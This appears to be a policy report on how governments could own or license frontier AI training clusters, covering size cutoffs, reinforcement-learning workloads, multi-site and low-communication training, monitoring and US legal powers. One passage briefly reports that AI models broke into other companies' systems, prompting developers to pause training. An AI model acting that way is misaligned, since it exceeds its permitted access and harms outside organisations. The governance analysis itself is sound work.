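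Barnett thinks governments that want restraint to last more than a few months would have to not only move the cutoff but also restrict some AI research, which would slow the rate of improvement. A government that wanted only to buy a few data centres would then also have to control what scientists may study. MIRI's draft agreement includes such restrictions, and its monitors would let larger training runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. Barnett thinks enforcement might be possible because few people can advance the frontier, though it would become much harder once AI systems could do the research themselves.

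How much this weakens the case for state ownership depends on the state's goal. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, and one small cluster in the wrong hands defeats that aim. A state that wants to see new capabilities first and gain time to prepare defences can tolerate some spread of those capabilities, as long as its defences keep up.

Barnett also warns that nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends tracking chips now, before governments know how low the limit will have to go. An inventory rule that required reports on every data centre above 50 MW would find the clusters that matter today, but it would miss a cluster of 460 H100s, which draws well under 1 MW. Officials would need sales records to find one that small.

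## Deciding which work makes a site a training facility

A size cutoff doesn't distinguish between a cluster that trains models and one that uses the same chips to answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) has made these two kinds of work hard to separate. Much of RL is inference, so a site that a company built to serve customers can also help train the company's next model. If the two kinds of work were separate, the state would waste money buying data centres that never train anything.

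### How reinforcement learning uses chips

In pre-training, all the chips in a cluster do much the same work. They run the model forward to predict the next piece of a text, then work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change. They constantly exchange results over fast links.

In RL, copies of the model first generate many attempts at each task, such as solving a maths problem or writing code. A grader, often a simple program that checks the answer or tests the code, then scores each attempt. Finally, a smaller set of chips uses the scored attempts to update the weights and sends the new weights to the copies, which start the next round.

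Generating attempts in reinforcement learning (RL) is inference, since the chips run the model just as they would for a customer. These chips don't need fast links to one another because they only have to send back their attempts and the scores, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains. According to the paper, RL can easily involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, compared with one in pre-training. That ratio exaggerates the difference in compute, because a forward pass during generation adds only one token (a word or part of a word) to an attempt, while a backward pass covers the whole attempt.

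*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure. It describes how their company, Prime Intellect, used RL to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world generated the attempts, some of them on consumer graphics chips, and a central cluster updated the weights. Each round needed 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. Sending the 62-gigabyte file of new weights to every contributor took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, enough checked attempts had arrived about 22 minutes later. The central cluster also took about 22 minutes to process a round, so it spent little time waiting. Contributors always worked with weights at least two rounds old, but in a trial on a smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm.

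Generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as the weight updates, or 82% of the total. One reason is that many attempts are useless. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the software discards them and generates more. Harder tasks lead to more discarded attempts, so Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to grow.

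The resulting model was only slightly better than the original. Its score on a maths competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which the new model seemed to do worse than the original. The experiment is good evidence that developers can separate generation from weight updates, but it only weakly supports the claim that scattered hardware can produce a frontier model.

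### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The new methods let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training. Post-training still costs $2 million, but its share of the total rises from 1% to 9%.

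Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI got better returns from post-training a smaller model, and lacked the time and data to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier versions, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

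Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the illustration would match the $20 million of pre-training after four months and reach $200 million after eight. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the training budget. These are outside estimates from September 2025, and developers don't appear to have published post-training's share for their 2026 models. But RL runs have become large projects. In August 2026, OpenAI referred to its "largest planned frontier RL run".

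Some work is hard to classify. A large model can write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether that compute should count towards the smaller model's training. Developers also run experiments to decide how to train the next model. Media reports suggest that these experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A law that covered only final training runs would exclude what was reportedly the largest use of OpenAI's compute.

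### Capability from longer running

A model can also become more capable after training if it runs for longer. It might write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. The processing this takes is inference-time compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for its effect, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

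effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference. The extra inference is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but it would perform like a model above the American figure of 10^26. The rule has limits because extra inference helps most with tasks that have checkable answers or take people a long time, and many methods reach a point where more inference adds nothing. That point is moving to higher levels of compute, though, and OpenAI has shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning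 model.

The consequences for governments depend on whether the extra inference happens in deployment or in training. Companies can spread inference in deployment over many locations, so officials would learn less by watching the largest data centres. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a company can use a new model for only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready.

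A developer can use long, compute-heavy runs to teach a model to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, choosing its moves with a search that called the model thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search. Within three days, the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. If it did, a data centre that did almost nothing but inference could do most of the computation for frontier training, and outsiders might not know how good the unreleased models had become.

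Ord sees a serious problem with adding inference to a training threshold. Existing thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and how much inference a model does depends on its users. This objection is weaker against a cutoff for clusters, because a cluster is also an object and its chips count whether they are used for training or inference. But a cluster cutoff does not cover inference that companies spread across many small sites.

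### Three legal tests for one site

A law could classify a site by what it can do (capacity), what its owner built it for (purpose) or what it is doing (use). An analysis of American chip export policy by IFP, a Washington think tank, includes examples of all three. The rules forbid sending certain chips to China if they "will be used in" a supercomputer, which is a test of use, and define a supercomputer partly by its performance, which is a test of capacity. IFP proposed a further rule for chips "designed or marketed for" data centres, which would test purpose.

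Suppose a company has a site with 200,000 H100s, twice a cutoff of 100,000. The site serves customers for 16 hours a day and runs RL for eight hours at night. At 40% utilisation, one night's RL comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the site does 10^26 FLOP of RL in about 43 nights.

| Test | Main evidence | Result for this site | How the owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Inventory of chips | State-owned at all hours | Build several smaller sites |
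| Purpose | Plans, contracts, network design | Probably stays private | Describe the site as customer service |
| Use | Job records, data traffic, inspections | Trains for a third of each day | Disguise the RL or move part of it |

Capacity is the simplest test because the result doesn't depend on the company's schedule. But the state would acquire a service that customers rely on all day, and would have to run it or lease it back. It would also have to take any site with the same capacity, even one that had never trained a model.

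Measuring capacity in operations per second, as is usual, can also miss sites that are good at RL. The speed of generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. Nvidia's H20 is slow at training, but IFP says it is 20% faster than an H100 at inference. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 213,211 H20s, which are equal to about 32,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but would be equal to about 256,000 for generating attempts in RL. The site looked too small to matter for pre-training, but it would be well above the cutoff for RL. IFP suggested adding memory bandwidth to the export rules, and an ownership law could do the same by applying the cutoff to whichever measure gives the higher total.

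**Purpose** is the weakest test. Pre-training needs a fast network across all of a site's chips, but generation for RL doesn't, so the building plans may not show that the site would be used for RL at night. The company could truthfully say that it built the site for customers and started RL later. If the law referred to the main purpose, that would be customer service, which takes up 16 hours a day, compared with eight for RL. A purpose can also change quickly. Nvidia optimised the H20 chip for inference, and most export limits didn't apply to it because inference played little part in developing frontier models when officials wrote the limits. Developers now use such chips for RL and to produce training data.

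**Use** is closest to what worries a government, but ownership of a building can't change every evening, so the law would need an annual total, such as 10^26 FLOP of training, and a definition of training. If only the weight updates counted, the example site would take 239 nights to reach that total instead of 43. The company could also move the updates to a second building with about 36,000 H100s. The large site would then do only inference, and the small one would be below the cutoff, so the state would own neither. To prevent this, the law would have to count the compute used to generate any attempts that a developer later uses to update weights, wherever the update happens.

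In practice, a use test can come to depend on size, as it did under the export rules. In 2025, when Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million Nvidia H20 chips, IFP calculated that the buyers would need around 500 separate data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 chips, to avoid building anything that counted as a supercomputer. IFP argued that this was so unlikely that Nvidia had a legal duty to investigate. Shortly afterwards, according to IFP, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told the company the exports broke the rule.

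A government should probably decide ownership by a site's capacity and regulate its use through a licence. The licence for a private site could allow customer service freely but require approval for any RL run that uses more than a set total of compute. This only works if someone outside the company can tell RL runs from customer service.

### Whether an outsider can tell the work apart

Developers can evidently tell their own workloads apart. In August 2026, after its models had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations went on. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic paused some training of unreleased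 models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

This is not surprising, since the company decides which jobs its chips run. But it doesn't help an inspector much, because the inspector would have had only the company's word that the runs had stopped. "Intended for deployment" is also hard to check because it describes a plan, and an inspector could not tell from the hardware whether a company meant to release a particular model.

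An inspector on site could check how often the machines receive new weights. In the INTELLECT-2 run, contributors received them roughly every half hour, whereas a service for customers can use the same weights for weeks. But if generation and updates happen in one building, nobody outside it can see these transfers. The company could also hide the pattern by sending new weights less often, since short delays seem to do little harm, or by changing the customers' model frequently.

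An inspector could also check a site's outputs. Prime Intellect needed to catch contributors who cheated by running a smaller, cheaper model. Each attempt came with a digital fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and a trusted checker repeated part of the work to see whether the fingerprint matched. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. An inspector could adapt this method to confirm which model a site was running, but not what the outputs were for, because a customer's answer and an RL attempt can come from exactly the same calculation. Some outputs may serve both purposes, since a company can save a customer's conversation, score it and train on it later. In that case, even the daytime work at the example site would be partly training.

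In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. The underlying technology for fifteen was already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person checked only seven, but Barnett is similarly cautious. He wants hardware that can distinguish training from inference without revealing much else, and says early versions must develop well beyond the prototype stage. If nobody trusts the monitors, the remaining options are to show inspectors every workload or to switch off the chips.

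*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests making cloud providers responsible for detecting when the compute spent on a model's inference passes a threshold set above the compute used to train it. Providers would have to learn something about what their customers are doing, so this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. It would also miss a developer that generated attempts on its own cluster. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. If the state took over a site that served the public, it could gain access to millions of people's conversations.

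If a contractor ran a state-owned site, the state would still need evidence of which jobs ran there, because the contractor would keep the job records. The state would need its own staff running the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. They could then refuse an RL job before it started instead of trying to recognise one from its traffic. They would still have to find out where customers' conversations went.

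### Few chips to run a model, many to run it at scale

This monitoring would cover only large sites, but a trained model can run at a small one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. He therefore considers inference much harder to restrain than training, and thinks preventing anyone from training a dangerous model would be far less burdensome than restraining its use.

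The reply is that running a model at scale takes more hardware than running it once. Kryś and colleagues point out that even when a model's weights are public, heavy use takes specialised hardware, which is typically in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford. Ord roughly estimates that a GPT-4-class model uses more compute in deployment than in pre-training once it has answered about 10 billion questions, and commercial frontier models usually pass that point. Barnett accepts that if dangerous capabilities required a great deal of inference, only large clusters might be able to supply it, and his proposed regime would already monitor those clusters.

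This reply is stronger against some dangers than others. Suppose a model on eight H100s finishes a task in a minute, and a harder task takes 10,000 times as much inference. The same eight chips could do the harder task in about a week. Doing it in a minute would take 80,000 H100s, assuming the chips could share the work perfectly. A state that owned the large sites could limit how many such tasks other people complete and how quickly. It could not stop a group willing to wait a week from completing one, which may be enough if the task is to plan an attack.

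AI research is different because it benefits from many copies of a model working at once. Barnett worries most about models that can automate this research, since they could rapidly improve training methods through inference alone. A company with such a model could make fast progress at a site never used for training. A capacity test would also put that site under state ownership, so covering data centres that only do inference would be an advantage in that case.

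## Training across several sites

A cutoff applied to each site separately can miss frontier models trained across several sites. The largest companies have begun to link data centres in different states to train a single model, and smaller groups have trained models on machines connected over the ordinary internet. A law on the largest clusters therefore needs an aggregation rule to determine when separate sites, owners or rentals count as one cluster.

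### Linked campuses

In October 2025 Microsoft opened an AI data centre near Atlanta and connected it by dedicated fibre-optic cable to a site of the same design in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to the technology news site GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", meaning the training of a single model. The company chose distant locations because it could not easily find enough land and power in one place. It has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network and plans to connect more sites. The announcement names no model that the two sites had trained together, so it is better evidence of the network's intended purpose than of its actual use.

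Google's linked sites are closer together. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes one group in Ohio and another in Iowa and Nebraska. In the second group, three sites are about 15 miles from each other and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Lockwood, in notes on training across clusters, quotes Google's statement that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites". Kryś and colleagues say that Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were each trained in several data centres, but the companies have not published the distances.

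In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) examined how large a training run a company could spread across several sites. Their hypothetical network has 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them in a ring. In about 100 days, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

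Every site would keep a full copy of the model and process its share of each batch of text. Before the next batch, the sites would average the changes that they had calculated for the weights. The run needs about 1.8 million batches, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Sevilla and Troynikov allow 5% of that time, about a quarter of a second, for the exchange:

- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre.
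- The model has 72 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the changes come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which takes about 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second.

The total is just under the limit. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres.

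Nobody has built this system, and its designers expect companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power. Long links can fail, and cables that cross state borders need many permits. But American utilities take more than 55 months to process a request for a connection of more than 200 MW, which gives companies a reason to split training across sites. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that linking sites would also ease Europe's shortage of power, but not its shortage of chips.

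Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data centre. While it was in force, Harned warned that developers might train frontier models on distributed compute without triggering its rules for clusters. The order's cutoff of about 100,000 H100s would still have covered every site in the 23-site system, because even the smallest would hold about 275,000 H100-equivalents. But a government that wants to own only a handful of sites needs a cutoff of around 500,000, which only three of the 23 would exceed. The state would then own about a fifth of the system, and the other 20 sites, with some 7.3 million H100-equivalents, could stay in private hands and still be used together for training. The aggregation rule therefore matters much more when the cutoff is high.

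### What should join two sites in law

Common ownership is the easiest test to apply, since company and property records mostly show who owns what. But it would cover far more than training. A rule that added up everything Google owned would count all its data centres as one cluster, including those that only serve customers. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a state using this test could end up owning most of the industry. The test could still miss a developer that rents, as OpenAI would at Abilene.

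Network links are a more direct sign that sites can work together, but they connect almost all sites. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the Atlanta site is connected to one in Wisconsin, to earlier AI supercomputers and to the company's data centres around the world. If every link counted, Microsoft's entire cloud would count as one cluster. Lawmakers could count only fast links, but newer training methods work over slow ones.

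A third possible test is who controls the training run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors take part without a central coordinator. A control test suits distributed training well because the coordinator has to assign the work. However, it risks penalising a site's owner for what a tenant does, and it depends on how a company uses its machines, which can change within a day.

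Control of a run still seems the best basis, because it connects the sites that actually produce a model and leaves a company's other data centres alone. A rule might read:

> Sites count as one cluster if they are assigned to the same training run by one company or by several acting under an agreement. The cluster's size is the total capacity assigned to the run, whoever owns the chips. Chips on firm order for delivery to those sites within a year count as installed. Anyone planning a multi-site run above the cutoff must notify the agency 90 days before it starts.

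The definition of "training run" would have to include sites that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The table shows how the rule applies to some difficult cases, with a cutoff of 500,000 H100s.

| Case | Common ownership alone | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company with 300,000 H100s and its subsidiary with 250,000, training separate models | One cluster of 550,000 | Two clusters, both below the cutoff |
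| The same two companies, training one model | One cluster of 550,000 | One cluster of 550,000 |
| A joint venture in which two companies with 300,000 each train one model | Two clusters, both below the cutoff | One cluster of 600,000 while they train together |
| A developer that rents 200,000 from each of three cloud providers for one run | Depends on what else each provider owns | One cluster of 600,000 |
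| A campus that adds 200,000 a year for three years | Crosses the cutoff when the third phase opens | Crosses up to a year earlier, when the company orders the third phase |

Affiliates are harder to classify when the parent owns only part of the company. A shareholder with 40% may run the machines, while one with 60% may be a passive investor. The agency should therefore look at who decides what the machines run, not at the size of the stake. Under the draft rule, a company could also stay below the cutoff by keeping its subsidiary's work separate. That is acceptable if the rule is meant to control large training runs, but not if it is meant to give the state ownership of any capacity that could support one.

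Joint ventures may last only a few months. If the state took ownership of both sites when the training run began, it would still own them after their former owners had stopped working together. A licence for the length of the run would suit this case better than a transfer of title.

With **rented capacity**, the developer owns none of the chips, and the three providers may know nothing about each other. If the state took the providers' buildings, it would punish them for a customer's conduct, and other providers would probably stop renting out large clusters. The developer should need the licence instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through cloud providers' billing records as possible today, but one provider's records do not show what a customer rents elsewhere. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* suggests having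 providers share this information through a government programme. They would not need to look at a customer's data or code. In a scheme Ansari cites, they would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold.

For **a campus built in phases**, the rule has to specify whether planned chips count or only installed ones. Counting only installed chips means the state has to buy a working campus in its third year, with customers already on it, while counting plans could let the state claim a site that may never exist. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming to be expandable to 10 gigawatts. A firm order for chips is a better sign than a plan of what a company will build, because cancelling an order usually costs money.

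When training is spread across several sites, a licence usually works better than state ownership. Ownership makes sense where one company owns all the sites and routinely uses them together, as Microsoft says it intends to. But OpenAI also uses Microsoft's network, so the company that controls a training run may not be the one whose buildings the state would take.

### Training with less communication

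The 23-site design needs enormous bandwidth because its sites exchange results after every batch. Low-communication training reduces that need by letting each site work alone for a while. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, which gives its total change.
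4. The sites average their changes and use the result to update the shared weights, from which they all start the next round.

With M sites, the simplest version of the last step is

new weights = starting weights − (1/M) × sum of the sites' changes

which gives the plain average of the sites' copies. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, improved on this by adding momentum, which means that each update also carries forward part of the earlier ones. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. Its authors found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025)

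Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each. One full set of changes is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If each step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, each site has to send

1,600 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 160 Gbit/s

If two sites exchange changes to the model's weights every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, the average data rate between them falls to about 0.3 Gbit/s. A legal definition that depends on link speed, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, is therefore a poor guide to whether two sites can train together.

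The average understates what the original DiLoCo needs, because its sites send everything at once and wait for the exchange to finish. Over a link of 0.3 Gbit/s, the exchange would take another 5,000 seconds, doubling the training time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) instead divides the weights into parts and sends each part at a different time while the chips keep working. It also reduces the numbers it sends to 4 bits each. The paper compares runs with two and four copies of models of up to a billion weights.

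Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site keep pace with the others, so one broken machine can hold up the whole run. This is a serious problem in large clusters, because a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds if each chip fails once a year on average. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each group of chips continue at its own speed. A central program combines the changes from whichever groups are ready, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional cluster that could also drop failed machines.

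The simulation covered only the failures. Douillard and colleagues also trained real models with up to 9 billion weights, which scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The company uses the method for ordinary engineering reasons: it keeps a run going when chips fail, lets old and new chips work together, and uses spare capacity available for only part of the day.

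### What developers have trained this way

The largest published training runs conducted over the internet are small by frontier standards. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the common approximation of 6 FLOP per weight per training token.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Approximate compute | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved participants |
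| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone with suitable chips |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 of them at a time. In each round they trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes to the model, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was 82.1%, although its model was about a seventh of the size.

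Training Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the same computation in about three and a half hours. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it did slightly worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differed in their data and methods, but the result still puts the best internet-trained model about three years behind the frontier.

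Training at separate sites can keep the chips busy while the model learns less from their work, because each site's copy of the model drifts from the others and some of the progress is lost when the changes are averaged. From published DiLoCo results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much. The fibre network in the 23-site design, by comparison, adds at most 5% to the training time. A company that can afford its own fibre therefore has little reason to accept the larger loss.

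The performance loss may shrink as models grow. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo with two or more copies usually did worse than conventional training, but that two copies did better once a model had more than several billion weights. Tests on models with 4 and 10 billion weights confirmed this. These models are still very small, and the results provide little evidence about training across thousands of sites.

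Finding enough chips is probably a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. It doubts they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous amount of hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimated compute behind GPT-4, in 100 days. Epoch AI expects decentralised training to stay behind the frontier this decade, though perhaps not very far behind.

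The draft aggregation rule would also work badly for a project like Covenant-72B. A central validator scored each contribution and chose which to include, so an agency could argue that somebody controlled the run. But many contributors had perhaps eight chips each, and the project had no large building for the state to own.

### Supports for the cutoff

According to recent analysis, including Barnett's, size cutoffs alone may not be enough to control distributed training. The problem is much less serious for linked campuses, which officials can easily find. Transformer notes that each site would still be too big to keep secret and that laying long cables requires large construction projects. The additional measures researchers propose are mainly for smaller clusters, which the cutoff was meant to exempt.

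A chip registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory, along with its owner, its location and any later sale. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all of them. Officials applying the aggregation rule could use the registry to see how many chips a company and its affiliates own, but they would also need cloud providers' records to see who was renting them. The burden on owners depends on which chips the registry covers. If it covered only data-centre chips, people with gaming computers would be unaffected, but a university would have to report every machine containing those chips that it bought, moved or sold.

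Barnett also mentions a limit on the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. In DiLoCo every site holds a full copy of the model, and training takes several times more memory than the weights alone, so the limit would restrict the size of the model an unmonitored site could help train. It would also affect people who only want to run a model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which takes at least 13 H100s to hold. A hospital running such a model on its own machines, perhaps to keep patients' records private, could need a monitored cluster.

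Inspectors could visit sites and compare the chips with the registry, but they would have many more sites to visit if the chips were spread across smaller ones. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, enough to fill 31 sites of 500,000 or 15,700 sites of 1,000. Officials could use electricity records to decide where to look, but Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Inspectors relying on these records would therefore visit some weather centres and banks. Ansari found no published study of how often such false alarms would occur.

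Whistleblower protection burdens ordinary owners the least, because it requires no register of chips and no access to anyone's building. A large run needs engineers who know what they are training and where, and a law could protect them from dismissal or lawsuits if they reported an undeclared run to the agency. This works only if someone knows that a run is illegal and chooses to report it, which is more likely in a company with thousands of employees than in a small group committed to the project.

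Barnett would go further and restrict research that advances distributed training. He also suggests that internet providers could look for data transfers that indicate a training run. The research restriction would be hard to confine to dangerous work, because Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly to keep ordinary training going when chips fail. A ban on such research would also make large legal clusters less reliable.

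Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues against controlling AI through compute in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He describes AI as one use of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, and argues that a government that tries to control it through compute ends up having to govern all distributed computing. He would regulate particular applications instead. The proposed supporting measures give his argument some force, since the registry covers hardware, the monitoring of transfers covers networks, and the research restrictions cover software.

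Mueller's objection is weaker against a policy that stops at the largest clusters. Officials can license a training run across Microsoft's linked sites without learning anything about a university's computers. The aim of preventing anyone from training a dangerous model creates pressure to go further, because the state would then have to account for small clusters too. Mueller's alternative, a rule about applications, takes effect only after someone has trained the model, when its weights may already have been copied.

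The promise that ordinary chips stay private can therefore mean two things. If it means only that owners keep title to their chips, all four supporting measures are consistent with it. If it also means that people can buy and use chips without reporting to the state, a registry breaks it for every chip covered, and a low memory limit breaks it for anyone who wants to run a large model. A government could reduce these effects by registering only data-centre chips and inspecting only sites above a published size, much as the 1946 Atomic Energy Act allowed exemptions for unimportant quantities of uranium. But some groups could then train modest models together without the government's knowledge.

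## Acquiring the facilities: legal powers and cost

A government that wants to own the frontier clusters can build its own, buy private ones from willing owners, or take them under a statute that provides compensation. It can also leave ownership unchanged and use priority orders to claim the clusters' output. In the United States, each route requires different action from Congress.

| Route | What the government needs first | What it pays | Main weakness |
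|---|---|---|---|
| Build new | Money from Congress, a site and power | The full cost of construction and chips | Takes years, and existing private clusters stay private |
| Buy | Money from Congress and a willing seller | The agreed price | The owner can refuse or hold out for more |
| Take by statute | An act of Congress, and money | Market value on the date of the taking | Long disputes over the price |
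| Priority orders | The Defense Production Act in force | The price of the computing time | No title, and the power expires |

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority when he thinks national defence calls for it (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could therefore order a cloud company to run a government training job next week and make its other customers wait, or order Nvidia to supply a federal site first.

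Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply, but on a small scale. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020, which would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt at the price calculated below.

The Defense Production Act lets officials move to the front of the queue for a cluster, but not take ownership of it. Title II of the original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

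The US government might not need to acquire the facilities. In a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts for a government project, and then control the distribution of the computing resources it needs. This could leave nobody else with enough compute for a frontier training run, which would amount to a ban on private runs without formal nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but calls its feasibility contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

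One obstacle is that the President must make two findings before he can control the general civilian market in a material. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government has no other way to meet its defence needs without significantly disrupting civilian supply. AI chips might well meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet if the government already has enough chips and mainly wants to keep everyone else from having them.

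The orders would also have to cover nearly all large-cluster capacity, because a company that kept 100,000 H100s, about 0.6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. To prevent that, the government would have to find work for every large cluster or pay for it to sit idle, and it would be difficult to describe payment for an idle cluster as a defence contract. The Act seems better suited to assembling a government project quickly than to excluding private ones.

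### A power that expires in December

The DPA is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended it for a few months at a time. The latest extension is section 2004 of H.R. 6500 (Congressional Record, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Four provisions have no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), but the power to issue priority orders does expire.

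The administration still uses the Defense Production Act. On 22 October Trump invoked it to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. He used the Act's funding powers, so this is little evidence of how a court would treat an order to hand over a company's computing capacity.

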